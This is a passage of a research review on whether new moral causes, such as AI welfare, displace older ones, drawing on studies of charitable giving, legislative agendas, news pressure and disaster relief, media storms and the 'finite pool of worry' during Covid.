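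According to Filiz-Ozbay and Uler, earlier research also mostly found that people substitute between giving time and giving money. A study that measures only donations can therefore miss losses to causes that depend on volunteers, such as a hospice that keeps all its donors but loses the volunteers who sit with patients.

### Needs that come to mind

Donors can only compare the needs they think of. *Cues, Attention, and Charitable Giving* (Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter, 2026) reports that a passing reference changed where people gave. In one experiment, British participants divided £10 between the British Red Cross, which would use its share in Britain, and the International Red Cross. Beforehand, they learned that they would later answer a short survey about either homelessness or victims of war. Those expecting the survey about war gave 12 percent more to the international charity than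 those expecting the one about homelessness, although the mention of the survey told them nothing about either charity. They were also more likely to name people abroad when asked whom they would most like to help.

Participants had to divide a fixed £10, so every extra pound for one charity was a pound less for the other. The experiment therefore shows that a cue can change people's choice between causes, but not that it would lower their giving to either one outside the laboratory.

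Henkel and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 105,000 existing donors to a large international charity in Germany. Donors whose letter asked them to give as part of a group in their neighborhood were 33 percent less likely to sign up for an additional donation than those who received the usual letter. Henkel and colleagues think the word "neighborhood" reminded donors of needs close to home. In a follow-up online experiment, people who saw this kind of appeal mentioned local recipients more often.

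The charity lost these donations although no other charity had asked for them. The experiment recorded only gifts to this charity, so the donors may have given the money to local causes or kept it. The effect was brief, with no difference in later fundraising rounds. If cues work this way in general, a new cause might have to stay in the news for its effect on other causes to last.

Henkel and colleagues reverse the similarity hypothesis, expecting publicity for one cause to help causes that share its features and hurt those that don't. Disaster news would then remind donors of other people in need and draw their attention away from elections, which fits the fall in political giving. This account also fits the pandemic evidence from Britain, where donors in areas with many Covid deaths became less responsive to appeals for disasters abroad.

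The German Facebook results don't fit the idea that an appeal for one cause reminds people of similar ones. The videos were about children in need, but donations to other children's projects seem to have fallen.

What a campaign promotes may explain the difference. In *Competition with a Common Purpose*, Jaag (2026) builds a model in which promoting a cause brings in more money for every organization working on it, while promoting one organization only moves money between them. A typhoon draws attention to a need that many charities can meet. A Save the Children video also shows a need, but it carries the charity's name and a button linking to its website, so a viewer who wants to help children has little reason to look for another charity.

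Jaag has no data to test this, and the model includes only organizations with similar aims, so the extra money for their shared cause could still come from unrelated causes. In that case, publicity for a cause would help the causes most like it and hurt less similar ones, while fundraising for a single organization would mostly hurt the organizations most like it.

These accounts lead to different predictions about AI welfare. If similarity determines which causes lose donations, most of the money that donors shift to a new AI welfare fund should come from animal charities and AI ethics groups. If cues matter more, a news story about possible suffering in AI systems might also remind people of animals and so raise donations to animal charities. Researchers could look for both effects by comparing donations in weeks with many news stories about AI welfare to donations in weeks when a fund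 was advertising.

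## Whether legislatures have a fixed amount of room for issues

Legislators have a fixed amount of time, whereas donors can give to a new cause by spending less on themselves. A legislature should therefore be one of the most likely places to find displacement. Downs and Zhu wrote mainly about the public's attention, but other political scientists have looked for similar limits in government by counting what officials discuss, investigate and pass into law.

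### How researchers count issues

Much of this work comes from the Comparative Agendas Project, an international network of researchers who assign each hearing, bill or written question to one topic on a shared list. They code each statement in a leader's speech separately. The American list, from the Policy Agendas Project, has 19 major topics, such as health and defense, and more than 200 subtopics. Civil rights, for example, has separate subtopics for age discrimination and voting rights.

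Because the list of topics stays the same, researchers can compare hearings from 1950 with hearings from 2000. But a fixed list can hide a new cause. Coders would have to put a hearing on AI welfare under an existing heading such as science and technology, where it would count the same as a hearing on satellites. Assigning each item only one topic also understates the range of a law that covers several subjects.

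### Long stability and sudden jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who started the American project, are best known for the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that policy on an issue usually changes very little for years and then changes a lot in a short time. Their book *The Politics of Information* (2012) traces this pattern to limited attention. Officials receive far more information than they can act on, so they ignore most of it. Ignored problems may keep getting worse until nobody can overlook them, and the government then rushes to catch up. Baumgartner and Jones call this "error accumulation".

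If a new cause pushes an older one aside, the older one might therefore lead later to a bigger law than it would have otherwise. A researcher who stopped counting too early would mistake a delay for a permanent loss. The delay can still do a lot of harm to people who needed the law sooner.

An issue can also be missing from the agenda for reasons other than competition from other causes. Between 1945 and the late 1990s, the House Agriculture Committee invited almost no witnesses to speak about civil rights, although the Department of Agriculture was discriminating against Black farmers in the South. Baumgartner and Jones attribute this to the committee's control over farm policy, which let its members keep the subject out.

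Work on one issue can also make it easier for a legislature to take up another. DeGolia (2014), in *Clustered Policy Attention and Punctuated Equilibrium*, points out that a legislator who has learned enough to write a law on air pollution already knows much of what a law on water pollution requires. When more Americans named the environment as the country's most important problem, Congress devoted a larger share of its hearings to health, welfare and science, and a smaller share to energy and defense. DeGolia doesn't claim that public concern caused these changes. Because the changes are in shares, the number of hearings on energy and defense may not have fallen.

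### What narrows a leader's speech

Committees can work on many issues side by side, but a president or prime minister can deal with only a few at a time. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas*, studied the annual speeches in which governments set out their plans, such as the American State of the Union address. They used about 50,000 statements from six countries:

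| Country | Years | Average statements per speech | Average diversity (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1945–2007 | 126 | 2.44 |
| United Kingdom | 1945–2008 | 73 | 2.40 |
| Denmark | 1953–2006 | 235 | 2.29 |
| Spain | 1982–2007 | 280 | 2.15 |
| United States | 1946–2005 | 268 | 2.12 |
| France | 1958–2006 | 42 | 1.80 |

The last column is Shannon's *H*, a measure from information theory of how evenly a speech covers the 19 topics. To calculate it, researchers multiply each topic's share *p* by the natural logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign:

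*H* = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

*H* is 0 if the whole speech is about one topic and 2.94 if all 19 topics get equal space. Suppose a speech has 100 statements, divided equally among four topics. Each topic contributes −0.25 × ln(0.25), or about 0.35, so *H* is 1.39. The table compares this speech with three others:

| Speech | Defense | Health | Schools | Farming | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.39 |
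| War year | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.94 |
| War year with a longer speech | 85 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.21 |
| War year with more on schools | 63 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 1.04 |

Jennings and colleagues expected speeches to become less diverse when leaders talked more about the core functions of government, which no government can ignore. They found this for four of the five functions they tested, but not for law and crime. When international affairs took up another 10 percent of a speech, *H* was about 0.10 lower. For the economy, defense and the running of government, it was 0.05 or 0.06 lower.

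Most other topics had the opposite effect. When education took up another 10 percent of a speech, for example, *H* was about 0.16 higher. Jennings and colleagues conclude that core issues crowd out "selective" ones, which governments can choose to leave alone, but don't crowd out each other. Most moral causes are selective in this sense. A war or a recession would then threaten a housing campaign more than a campaign for AI welfare would.

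However, *H* doesn't show which topics lost room. In the last row of the table, schools take space from every other topic, but *H* still rises because the speech is divided more evenly among topics. *H* usually rises when a small topic grows and falls when a large one does. Jennings and colleagues argue that the size of the core topics doesn't fully explain their results, but they infer the crowding out from changes in *H* and don't count the statements that each topic lost. *H* can also fall when no topic loses any statements, as in the third row. Jennings and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for the length of each speech.

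The result for defense also depends on one country. Without the American speeches, more talk of defense no longer went with less diversity.

Any narrowing was mostly temporary. Only about a third of a change in diversity carried over to the next year, so if a war lowered *H* by 0.5, *H* would be about 0.17 below normal a year later and 0.06 below after two years. This suggests that speeches soon become as varied as before, though not necessarily on the same topics.

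Even these speeches don't have a fixed length. In Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain and France, they tended to get longer over the decades.

### Danish councils with longer agendas

In *Why Can Some Political Systems Handle More Issues than Others?*, Peter Mortensen accepts that every political agenda is limited, in that far more issues could deserve attention than receive it. The limit could still differ between agendas and change over time. In *Why Are Some Policy Agendas Larger than Others?* (2016), Mortensen and Henrik Seeberg argued that governments sometimes respond to more problems by dealing with more issues.

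The idea has been tested on local councils in Denmark, where a 2007 reform created 98 municipalities. *Local Agendas*, by the Aarhus Research Group on Local Policy Agendas, reports that researchers have classified about 250,000 items from some 10,000 council agendas, or roughly 25 per agenda. Students labeled some of the items and trained a computer program to label others. The labels cover 189 subtopics, including elder care and park maintenance.

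Mortensen and Seeberg found that councils facing worse local problems had larger agendas. This difference was greatest where many committees could bring problems to the council's attention. Agendas were also somewhat larger when center-left parties held office.

This is good evidence against a strictly fixed agenda, but councils can still drop some items when they add others. Suppose a council normally discusses 25 items at a meeting. After a factory closes, the next agenda has eight extra items on unemployment but only 30 items in total. The agenda has grown by five items and other subjects have lost three, a substitution rate of 3 ÷ 8, or about 0.38. To estimate displacement, researchers would need to know how much the whole agenda grows for each item added on the new problem.

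Local councils are especially useful for studying this because there are many of them under the same national laws and in the same economy. Researchers can compare councils that took up an issue with councils that didn't, which they can't do with a single national legislature.

In a later study of the same 98 municipalities over seven years, Mortensen, Seeberg and Martin Bækgaard found larger and more varied agendas where professional administrators made up more of the workforce. The relationship was weaker where elected politicians were more involved in making policy. If it is causal, a government can make room for new issues by hiring people to work on them, although it then has to fund their salaries.

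### The expansion of the American agenda

Congress took up many new issues between the late 1950s and the late 1970s. Baumgartner and Jones measured this by counting hearings and the number of subtopics that had at least one:

| Year | Hearings | Subtopics with a hearing | Hearings per subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1,508 | 143 | 10.5 |
| 1952 | 828 | 102 | 8.1 |
| 1975 | 1,809 | 196 | 9.2 |

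Between 1947 and 1975, Congress added 301 hearings and 53 subtopics. If it still covered all the subtopics from 1947, it could have given each new one five or six hearings without taking any from the others. New issues therefore didn't have to fit into a fixed number of hearings, though the totals can't show whether older subtopics lost any.

By contrast, the number of hearings on proposed laws fell from the early 1950s until 2007, while the number of subtopics they covered rose until the late 1970s. Until then, the established subtopics as a group must have lost hearings. New issues may have caused part of this loss, but the total was falling anyway, and one hearing on a long bill can replace several on short ones.

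In contrast, Congress held more hearings on other matters, such as how agencies were running existing programs, and the number of these hearings stayed high after the late 1970s. Once Congress had created a program, its committees kept checking on it. So a cause can lose its place in debates over new laws but still get regular attention from the committee that oversees its program.

In *The Great Broadening* (2019), Jones, Theriault and Whyman extended this work to a wider set of records, including bills, votes in Congress and Supreme Court decisions. They distinguish "broadening", when the government enters new areas, from "thickening", when it passes more and longer laws in areas where it is already active. They think a series of social movements played a very important part in the broadening. If so, new moral causes made the agenda larger, as the complement view predicts.

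Scott (2019), in *Book Review*, finds this explanation plausible but criticizes the book for not seriously considering others. For example, Democrats controlled the House for all but four years between 1940 and 1995, which may have made it easier to pass laws. Jones, Theriault and Whyman call their work a "plausibility analysis" and don't claim to have proved their case.

The expansion may also have led to a later contraction. On the Policy Agenda podcast's *The Great Broadening with Bryan Jones, Sean Theriault, and Michelle Whyman*, Theriault described an unspoken deal in which each party let the other bring the government into new areas. In the late 1970s, Republicans began to push back against how far it had gone. The range of subjects in lawmaking hearings then shrank, a decline that researchers who stopped counting in 1979 would have missed. If new causes provoked this reaction, they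 may have made room for themselves but left less for causes that came later.

### Speeches, questions and laws

In Spain, written parliamentary questions have far more room for issues than the government's annual speech, which contained an average of 280 statements. The Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP 26 — Program* (2026) describes a study of nearly 940,000 written questions that members of the lower house submitted to the government between 1996 and 2023, or roughly 34,000 a year. A member can submit a question about a new subject without stopping a colleague from asking about pensions. But officials still have to answer every question, so when there are very many, those about older causes may get less careful replies.

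Committees can take on more work more easily than the full chamber can. Several can meet on the same morning, and Congress can hire more staff to prepare their work, but floor debates, where all members take part, happen one at a time. A new issue is therefore more likely to displace older ones when its supporters need a floor debate and a vote than when they need a committee inquiry.

A venue with little space can still change quickly. Bevan and Jennings (2012), in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared speeches, laws and budgets in the United States and Britain from 1951 to 2003. Speeches followed the public's priorities more closely, because leaders can change what they talk about without the agreement and procedure that laws and budgets require. A leader could cut a paragraph on housing from a speech, for example, while officials kept drafting the same housing bill. Speeches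 are therefore a good place to look for early signs of displacement, but they may exaggerate how much policy changes.

### What crises push aside

Congress held 680 fewer hearings in 1952 than in 1947, on 41 fewer subtopics. Baumgartner and Jones date this decline to the Korean War, and the numbers recovered afterwards. If hearings on the war had only replaced others, the total would have stayed the same. The comparison overstates the fall, however, because Congress holds more hearings in the first year of its two-year term, and only 1947 was a first year.

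In *The legislative agenda in Ireland, 1922-2021*, Little (2023) found that the mix of issues in Irish legislation changed considerably over the long run, but found no evidence that weak or negative economic growth affected how stable it was. Governments that stayed in office tended to keep working on their own issues. This seems to conflict with the evidence from speeches, in which talk of the economy left less room for other subjects. Perhaps leaders talk about a recession while their ministries carry on with the bills they had already planned. The amount of legislation could also have fallen without changing the mix, since a legislature that passed 20 percent fewer bills on every subject would have the same mix as before.

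Evidence about Covid is thinner, and the broadest study concerns voters rather than legislatures. In a paper for the Comparative Agendas Project's 2026 conference, Jennings and Bevan used 458 months of British polls, from 1977 to 2024, asking people to name the most important issue. When more people named the economy, answers usually concentrated on fewer issues. The most notable exception came during Covid, so even a very large crisis doesn't always narrow public attention in the usual way.

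Two other papers from the conference look at legislatures. Maria Alejandra Costa studied Argentine bills and resolutions from 2020 to 2022 and found that they gave disproportionate attention to organizations the government already saw as likely to be useful. Costa judged perceived usefulness partly by the organizations' earlier contracts and their mentions in ministries' social media posts. A new cause whose organizations have few such ties might therefore do badly in an emergency, even if nobody objects to it.

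Sarah Reckhow, Alexandra Stinson and Drayton Willey found that Congress gave less attention to schools after the No Child Left Behind law of the early 2000s, while test scores fell from about 2013 and dropped faster during the pandemic. The decline in attention began years before Covid, so the pandemic can't have started it, but a researcher who compared only 2019 with 2021 could easily have blamed the pandemic for all of it.

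None of these papers was designed to test whether the issues that Covid pushed off a legislature's agenda later came back. Denmark would be a good place to test this. Researchers could compare councils in areas with many Covid cases to councils in areas with few, and count agenda items on subjects such as parks and libraries before, during and after the pandemic. The counts would show whether the harder-hit councils had caught up on those items by 2024 or had dropped them for good.

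### When a law or hearing is lost

A law is lost to a new cause if the legislature would have passed it without that cause and never does. Suppose a legislature passes 50 laws in an ordinary year, five of them on housing, until a new issue arrives:

| What happens | Housing laws | All laws | Housing's share | Lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature passes five extra laws on the new issue | 5 | 55 | 9.1% | No |
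| A law on the new issue takes the time set aside for a housing bill, which dies | 4 | 50 | 8.0% | Yes, one law |
| The same bill passes the following year, in addition to that year's usual five | 4, then 6 | 50, then 51 | 8.0%, then 11.8% | No, but it comes a year late |
| Legislators combine two housing bills into one | 4 | 49 | 8.2% | No |

Housing's share falls from 10 percent in all four cases, but only one of them involves a lost law. The last case is common enough to affect counts of laws. The American banking law of 1933 was 53 pages long, while the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010 was 848 pages. Researchers who count laws should therefore also check whether a missing bill has become part of a longer one.

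The best candidates for laws lost to a new issue are bills that had already made progress, such as those a committee approved but the full chamber never debated. Some of these would have failed anyway, so if 60 percent of such bills normally become law and ten run out of time because of a new issue, the best estimate is six lost laws. Researchers would also need evidence that the new issue used up the time, since a bill can stall because its sponsor lost an election or its supporters fell out.

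Hearings are easier to trace because committees schedule them in advance. If a committee cancels a hearing on unsafe rental housing to hold one on AI welfare, and never reschedules the housing hearing, the new issue has displaced the old one. This can matter even when no bill is pending, because officials no longer have to explain to the committee why they stopped inspecting apartments.

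## What happens to other stories when one fills the news

In May 1999, a storm in India killed a reported 278 people. On the same day, a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The Columbine massacre had taken place a month earlier, so American television networks covered the shooting extensively, and didn't report the storm. A storm of about the same size had struck India roughly a year before, when there was less competing news, and the networks reported it. Two days later the American ambassador declared that earlier storm a disaster, which released US aid. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims received no relief from the US government.

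Two storms are weak evidence, since the earlier one may have done damage that the death toll doesn't show. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters that struck 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. They asked whether victims were less likely to get American help when something unrelated was filling the news.

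### Measuring news pressure

News pressure is the amount of other newsworthy material competing for coverage at a given time. Researchers can't observe the stories that editors turned down, so Eisensee and Strömberg measured how long the evening newscasts spent on their first three segments. Editors put a very big story first and give it more time, which leaves less for the stories after it.

On August 5, 1968, for example, the first three segments took 430 seconds on CBS, 490 on ABC and 600 on NBC. The middle figure, 490 seconds, is that day's news pressure. Daily news pressure averaged a little under eight minutes. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the networks spent an average of 16.5 minutes on their first three segments, all of them about the trial. NBC reported nothing else that evening, CBS reported one other story, and ABC reported four.

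For each disaster, they averaged news pressure over the following 40 days. They also compared disasters within the same month of the year, because floods, storms and news are all seasonal, and there is usually less news in May and June.

### The Olympics as a natural experiment

Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than those that didn't. That gap is a misleading measure of coverage's effect, because the covered disasters tended to be worse. Officials may also tell reporters about disasters they already plan to help with, in which case the relief decision leads to the coverage.

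The Olympic Games avoid both problems. Organizers set the dates years ahead, and the Games don't affect how severe an earthquake is. They also get a lot of airtime, averaging 3.6 network stories a day. Elections would have worked less well because they directly affect what officials do, and the Super Bowl gets too little coverage and comes at the same time every year.

The table shows the estimated effects of the Olympics and of a fairly large rise in news pressure:

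| | Chance of network coverage | Chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Average disaster | 12% | 19% |
| 2.4 more minutes on the first three segments | −4 points | −3 points |
| Disaster during the Olympics | −5 points | −6 points |

These effects are large for disasters that already had little chance of coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg calculate that a disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

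### How lost airtime becomes lost aid

Disasters that coincided with the Olympics or with high news pressure received less coverage and less relief. Deaths and injuries were no lower in these disasters, so lower need doesn't explain the results. This suggests that other news displaced aid as well as coverage. If the other news affected relief only by reducing coverage, dividing the drop in relief by the drop in coverage gives the effect of coverage on relief.

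If 100 disasters strike while the first three segments are running 2.4 minutes longer than usual, about four lose their coverage and about three lose their relief. So coverage decided whether victims got help in roughly three out of every four disasters that dropped out of the news. The paper's own estimate, which also uses the Olympics, is about 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 20 percent to more than 100. The evidence that coverage affects relief is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large the effect is.

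The weakest step is the assumption that other news affects relief only through coverage. An ambassador absorbed in the Simpson trial might forget about a flood. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the four Summer Games that had caused political disputes, and relief still fell by as much during the others. They also dropped the periods of highest news pressure and got a similar but less precise estimate. The Olympics alone imply an effect of 110 percentage points, which is impossible and a little worrying. Chance could easily produce that figure, but so could the Games distracting officials.

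The result applies to disasters of middling newsworthiness. The 2004 tsunami was certain to get relief and many small landslides were certain to get none, whatever the networks showed. Coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points on average across all disasters. New causes more often resemble the middling disasters, because their supporters could persuade an official on a quiet news day but not on a busy one.

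The Olympics took airtime but no aid money, so a study of budgets alone would have missed the connection between the Games and the lost relief. The US disaster office may have given the relief these victims lost to other victims, but the data record only whether each disaster received relief.

### What officials do when fewer people are watching

Officials can also time their actions to coincide with a busy news day. In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (2018), Durante and Zhuravskaya studied the timing of attacks in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli attacks were more likely the day before important, predictable events dominated American news, but only when the attacks risked civilian casualties and could be postponed without serious drawbacks. They found no such pattern in Palestinian attacks.

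Surprise events fill the news just as scheduled ones do, but nobody can plan an attack around them, so comparing the two helps test whether attacks are deliberately timed. According to an earlier draft of *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* (2015), the timing of Israeli attacks was linked only to predictable events, which is hard to explain without planning. The timing of retaliation was linked to the news calendar only when fighting was less intense and a response could wait.

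In a policy brief on the research, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2017) quote a description of military planning in which commanders schedule helicopter operations after dark so that they are harder to photograph, and consider how a photograph of a tank would look on CNN before deciding whether to send one in. This makes it more believable that commanders plan around American coverage, though the passage is about how an operation looks, not when it happens. The timing results don't show that the total number of attacks rose, since commanders may only have moved them by a few days. Even if they did, Americans would have seen less coverage of the civilians who were hurt.

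American legislators also seem to respond when scrutiny drops. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, looked at 200 sizable disasters in the United States since 2005. Evening newscasts normally spent about nine minutes of their half hour on politics. When a disaster struck, they cut this by about 0.6 minutes, and political coverage returned to normal after about three days.

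They then examined House votes on 1,525 bills that interest groups had publicly supported or opposed. Representatives voted with the groups that had given them the most money about 81 percent of the time, and somewhat more often when the groups had given more. This link between money and votes was almost three times as strong on the day of a disaster, and more than twice as strong the day after. It strengthened even among representatives from states the disaster had spared, so local damage doesn't explain the change.

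House leaders could have produced the same pattern by rushing through bills that donors cared about, but Kaplan and colleagues found no increase in the number of votes or in the money behind the bills. They can't say whether donations bought the extra votes or whether members used the chance to vote as they privately preferred. The cut of 0.6 minutes is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Local papers and ordinary conversation probably turned to the disaster too, and the researchers treat the newscasts as a rough measure of overall public scrutiny. Balles, Matter and Stutzer reached virtually the same result, but they used nearly the same data, so their work adds less confirmation than it seems to.

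Casilli's complaint that AI welfare draws attention away from data workers would matter for the same reason. If fewer reporters investigated the companies that employ them, managers might find it easier to ignore the workers.

### Which subjects push out which

A big story may displace mainly the subjects that editors already consider less important. In the days before a hurricane or flood, newscasts ran more stories about it without cutting coverage of politics. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that lighter subjects, such as celebrity news, lost time first. Even large disasters abroad barely reduced coverage of American politics.

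Causes that editors treat as optional are likely to lose coverage when another story fills the news. In *The Crowding-Out Effect*, Monika Djerf-Pierre (2012) studied 30 years of Swedish television news and found that the economy and armed conflict, in times of crisis, were the main subjects that pushed out coverage of the environment. Jennings and colleagues reported a similar pattern in leaders' speeches, where international affairs and the economy seemed to leave less room for subjects that governments can put off.

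Environmental problems did not push each other out, however. In a companion study, Djerf-Pierre counted every environmental story on Sweden's main public news program from 1961 to 2010. When one kind of environmental problem got more coverage, the others usually did too. Part of this could be due to events like international summits, which gave reporters several environmental stories at once. But if these problems had mainly competed for one environmental slot, coverage of one should have tended to fall when coverage of another rose.

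Eisensee and Strömberg found the same pattern over periods of a few days. Networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. The researchers had considered the opposite possibility, that viewers and editors tire of disasters, which would make a second earthquake less newsworthy than the first.

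A reporter who has just learned how earthquakes damage buildings can write the next earthquake story faster. Something similar could happen with AI, since a reporter looking into how a company treats its models might also meet the people who label its data. On this evidence, AI welfare is most likely to take coverage from stories that aren't about AI. A war or a recession would be a bigger threat to coverage of any AI question, including welfare, than another AI question would be.

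### Media storms

A media storm is a sudden, sustained surge in coverage of one subject. In 2014, Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave introduced a way to identify media storms and applied it to American and Belgian news. They found that coverage is divided less evenly among subjects during storms than at other times, but changes less abruptly from day to day.

Two newsroom habits keep heavy coverage of a story going. Once editors decide that a story is big, they accept follow-up stories that they would normally turn down. They also watch their competitors, so heavy coverage in one outlet prompts more in others. *A topic among others*, a study based on interviews with Finnish journalists about the Covid pandemic, describes how newsrooms assign staff to such a story until they run out of angles and sources. By then, reporters may struggle to get editors to accept more stories about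 it.

Because outlets follow each other, their coverage becomes more alike during a media storm. This makes a storm worse for other subjects than an ordinary big story is. A housing campaign that one newspaper turns away can normally try another, but during a storm every newspaper may have put its reporters on the same subject.

A newspaper can add pages on a terrorist attack and still print all its usual stories, so uneven coverage alone doesn't prove that other subjects got less. But in a half-hour newscast, extra minutes on one story leave less time for the others.

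Media storms can also keep other storms from starting. According to UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, newer research by Boydstun and colleagues found that a storm needs a dramatic event, a receptive political climate and "oxygen", which includes free space on the news agenda. A scandal about working conditions that breaks in the first week of a war may therefore never become a storm. Researchers would see no fall in coverage, because the scandal never received any.

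An issue that misses out on a media storm can get less attention from Congress. Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, studied media coverage and congressional hearings, and found that coverage increases Congress's attention to an issue more when the coverage is part of a storm. Twenty stories in one week may thus bring more hearings than twenty stories over a year.

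### Online news and the limit on space

Online news should weaken the limit on space, because a website has no fixed length and its editors can add stories every day. Even television news could run longer in an emergency. On September 11, 2001, networks abandoned the half-hour format, and their first three segments lasted 90 minutes.

The pandemic is a good test of whether this protects other subjects. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) sorted 271,854 print and online articles about risks, published by 17 American news outlets from 2000 to 2021, into 32 topics. With Covid, the number of articles about risk rose by 72 percent, but coverage of the opioid crisis and of women's health still fell. The researchers call this a "crowding out" effect.

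If these figures are right, some topics lost coverage even though the total grew a lot. This is probably because reporters' time is limited. A health reporter who spends the day on infection rates can't also visit an addiction clinic, however much space the website has. Readers' time is also limited, as Castaldo and colleagues point out.

The size of the loss is uncertain, though. Bryce and colleagues had no unaffected country to compare with, and they don't say how far opioid coverage fell. Their software also sorted articles by vocabulary, so it might have counted an article about people who overdosed during lockdown under infectious disease if the article mentioned the virus often enough. Opioid coverage would then appear to fall even though the article was mostly about the opioid crisis.

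Counts by topic can hide displacement as well as exaggerate it. Some topics grew because they became part of the pandemic story. Articles on job security rose by 255 percent and those on children's education by 216 percent, largely because businesses and schools had closed. A campaigner for smaller classes might have found more articles about schools but fewer about class size.

The 72 percent rise is also only in articles that mention risk. Some of the additional articles may have replaced ones that didn't, such as restaurant reviews and match reports, so the figure doesn't show that these outlets published 72 percent more news.

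### Unequal coverage without displacement

The largest recent dataset on disaster news covers 135 million online articles from 466 outlets in 123 countries. Fetzer and Garg (2026), in *Uneven patterns of cross-border media coverage following natural disasters*, used it to measure how much more often foreign outlets mentioned a country in the first days after a disaster there. They studied 2,662 disasters. Mentions rose by about 8 percent after earthquakes but by less than 1 percent after floods, and they did not detectably rise after droughts. (An earlier version, *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (2025), had found no reliable increase for floods either.)

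Where a disaster happened also affected how much coverage it got. In the study's model of German news, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about the same extra coverage as one that kills 43 in Italy.

These differences in coverage don't show that Italian storms take coverage from storms in Bangladesh. If Italy had no storms for a year, German editors might report no more about Bangladesh than before. To measure displacement, researchers would have to check whether coverage of a flood falls when an earthquake strikes somewhere else. Fetzer and Garg's method removes much of the information needed for this, because it adjusts for how busy the news was around the world on each day. That adjustment is sensible for comparing disasters, but Eisensee and Strömberg used busy days to detect displacement. Researchers could use the same 135 million articles to repeat that test for online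 news.

Eisensee and Strömberg blur this distinction at one point. They estimate that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people to be as likely to get coverage as a volcano that killed one. From such gaps they conclude that the media bring extra relief to victims of volcanoes and earthquakes "at the expense of" victims of epidemics and droughts. But only their results on news pressure are evidence that one story pushes out another.

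### A cause that is in the news every week

The best evidence of displacement in the news comes from events that end within weeks. Most causes can wait that long. A housing charity, for example, can publish its report after the Olympics. Disaster victims can't wait, because 85 percent of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. A House vote held while reporters are busy elsewhere is also final. So a brief event does lasting harm mainly when someone makes an important decision during it.

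A new moral cause is more likely to get a story now and then for years than a sudden surge of coverage. Coverage outside surges makes up most of the news. The 14 biggest surges that Bryce and colleagues identified accounted for only about 3 percent of the articles they studied. Occasional coverage is much harder to study than a surge because it has no clear start or end, so researchers can't compare the days before it with the days after.

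Eisensee and Strömberg's estimates give a rough idea of the scale. Suppose the networks ran a story about AI welfare near the top of the news once a week, and it added two minutes to the first three segments. Averaged over the week, news pressure would rise by about 0.29 minutes a day (2 ÷ 7). Each extra minute lowers a disaster's chance of coverage by about 1.6 percentage points, so the chance would fall by about half a point. With around 150 disasters a year, fewer than one a year would lose its coverage.

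This assumes that a small permanent increase works like the temporary ups and downs in the data, but editors might adapt to a permanent one. It also assumes much more prominence than most new causes get. Still, a loss of that size would continue every year, unlike the effect of the Olympics, which end after two weeks.

The loss could be much larger within a single newsroom. Suppose a newspaper has one reporter who covers the ethics of AI and writes two articles a week. If one of them is now about AI welfare, she writes half as much about biased hiring software and data workers, even though the newspaper as a whole has hardly changed. This might not happen if her editor responds to the new interest by hiring a second reporter. Researchers could check for such losses by counting articles by reporter as well as by subject.

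## Whether new worries drive out old ones

American news outlets cut their coverage of the opioid crisis during the pandemic. Weber's theory of a finite pool of worry predicts that their readers became less worried about the crisis, while the weaker hypothesis of a finite pool of attention predicts only that they thought about it less.

Covid is a good test because it began suddenly and frightened people almost everywhere. Most of the research is on how it affected concern about climate change, partly because several teams were already running surveys on that subject.

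### Worry in six cities

Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. An earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), used about 15,000 survey responses collected in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York between December 2019 and August 2020. It also used 5,000 responses from a national American survey, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

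As people paid more attention to Covid and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but were no less worried about it. When coverage of Covid rose on Twitter and in the news, coverage of climate change and terrorism fell. Coverage of unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic was damaging, rose.

In the surveys, the changes were very small. The regression tables for *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* imply roughly these changes, in points on the survey's scales, for a tenfold rise in daily Covid cases:

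| Threat | Worry about it | Thinking about it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Terrorism | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| The economy | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Losing work | +0.14 | +0.14 |

For comparison, people one step further left on the ideology scale were 0.16 points more worried about climate change. The survey evidence for a limit on attention is therefore much weaker than the evidence from social media.

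In the same tables, worry about climate change fell by about 0.001 points a day over the whole period, or between 0.1 and 0.4 points in total. Sisco and colleagues adjusted for this trend to isolate the effect of case numbers. That makes sense if the trend had another cause, such as people giving milder answers when they see the same questions again. But if the pandemic gradually reduced worry about the climate, the adjustment would remove that effect too. Worry about terrorism also drifted down, while worry about jobs and the economy did not. The pandemic may therefore still have reduced climate worry, even though that worry didn't fall when cases rose.

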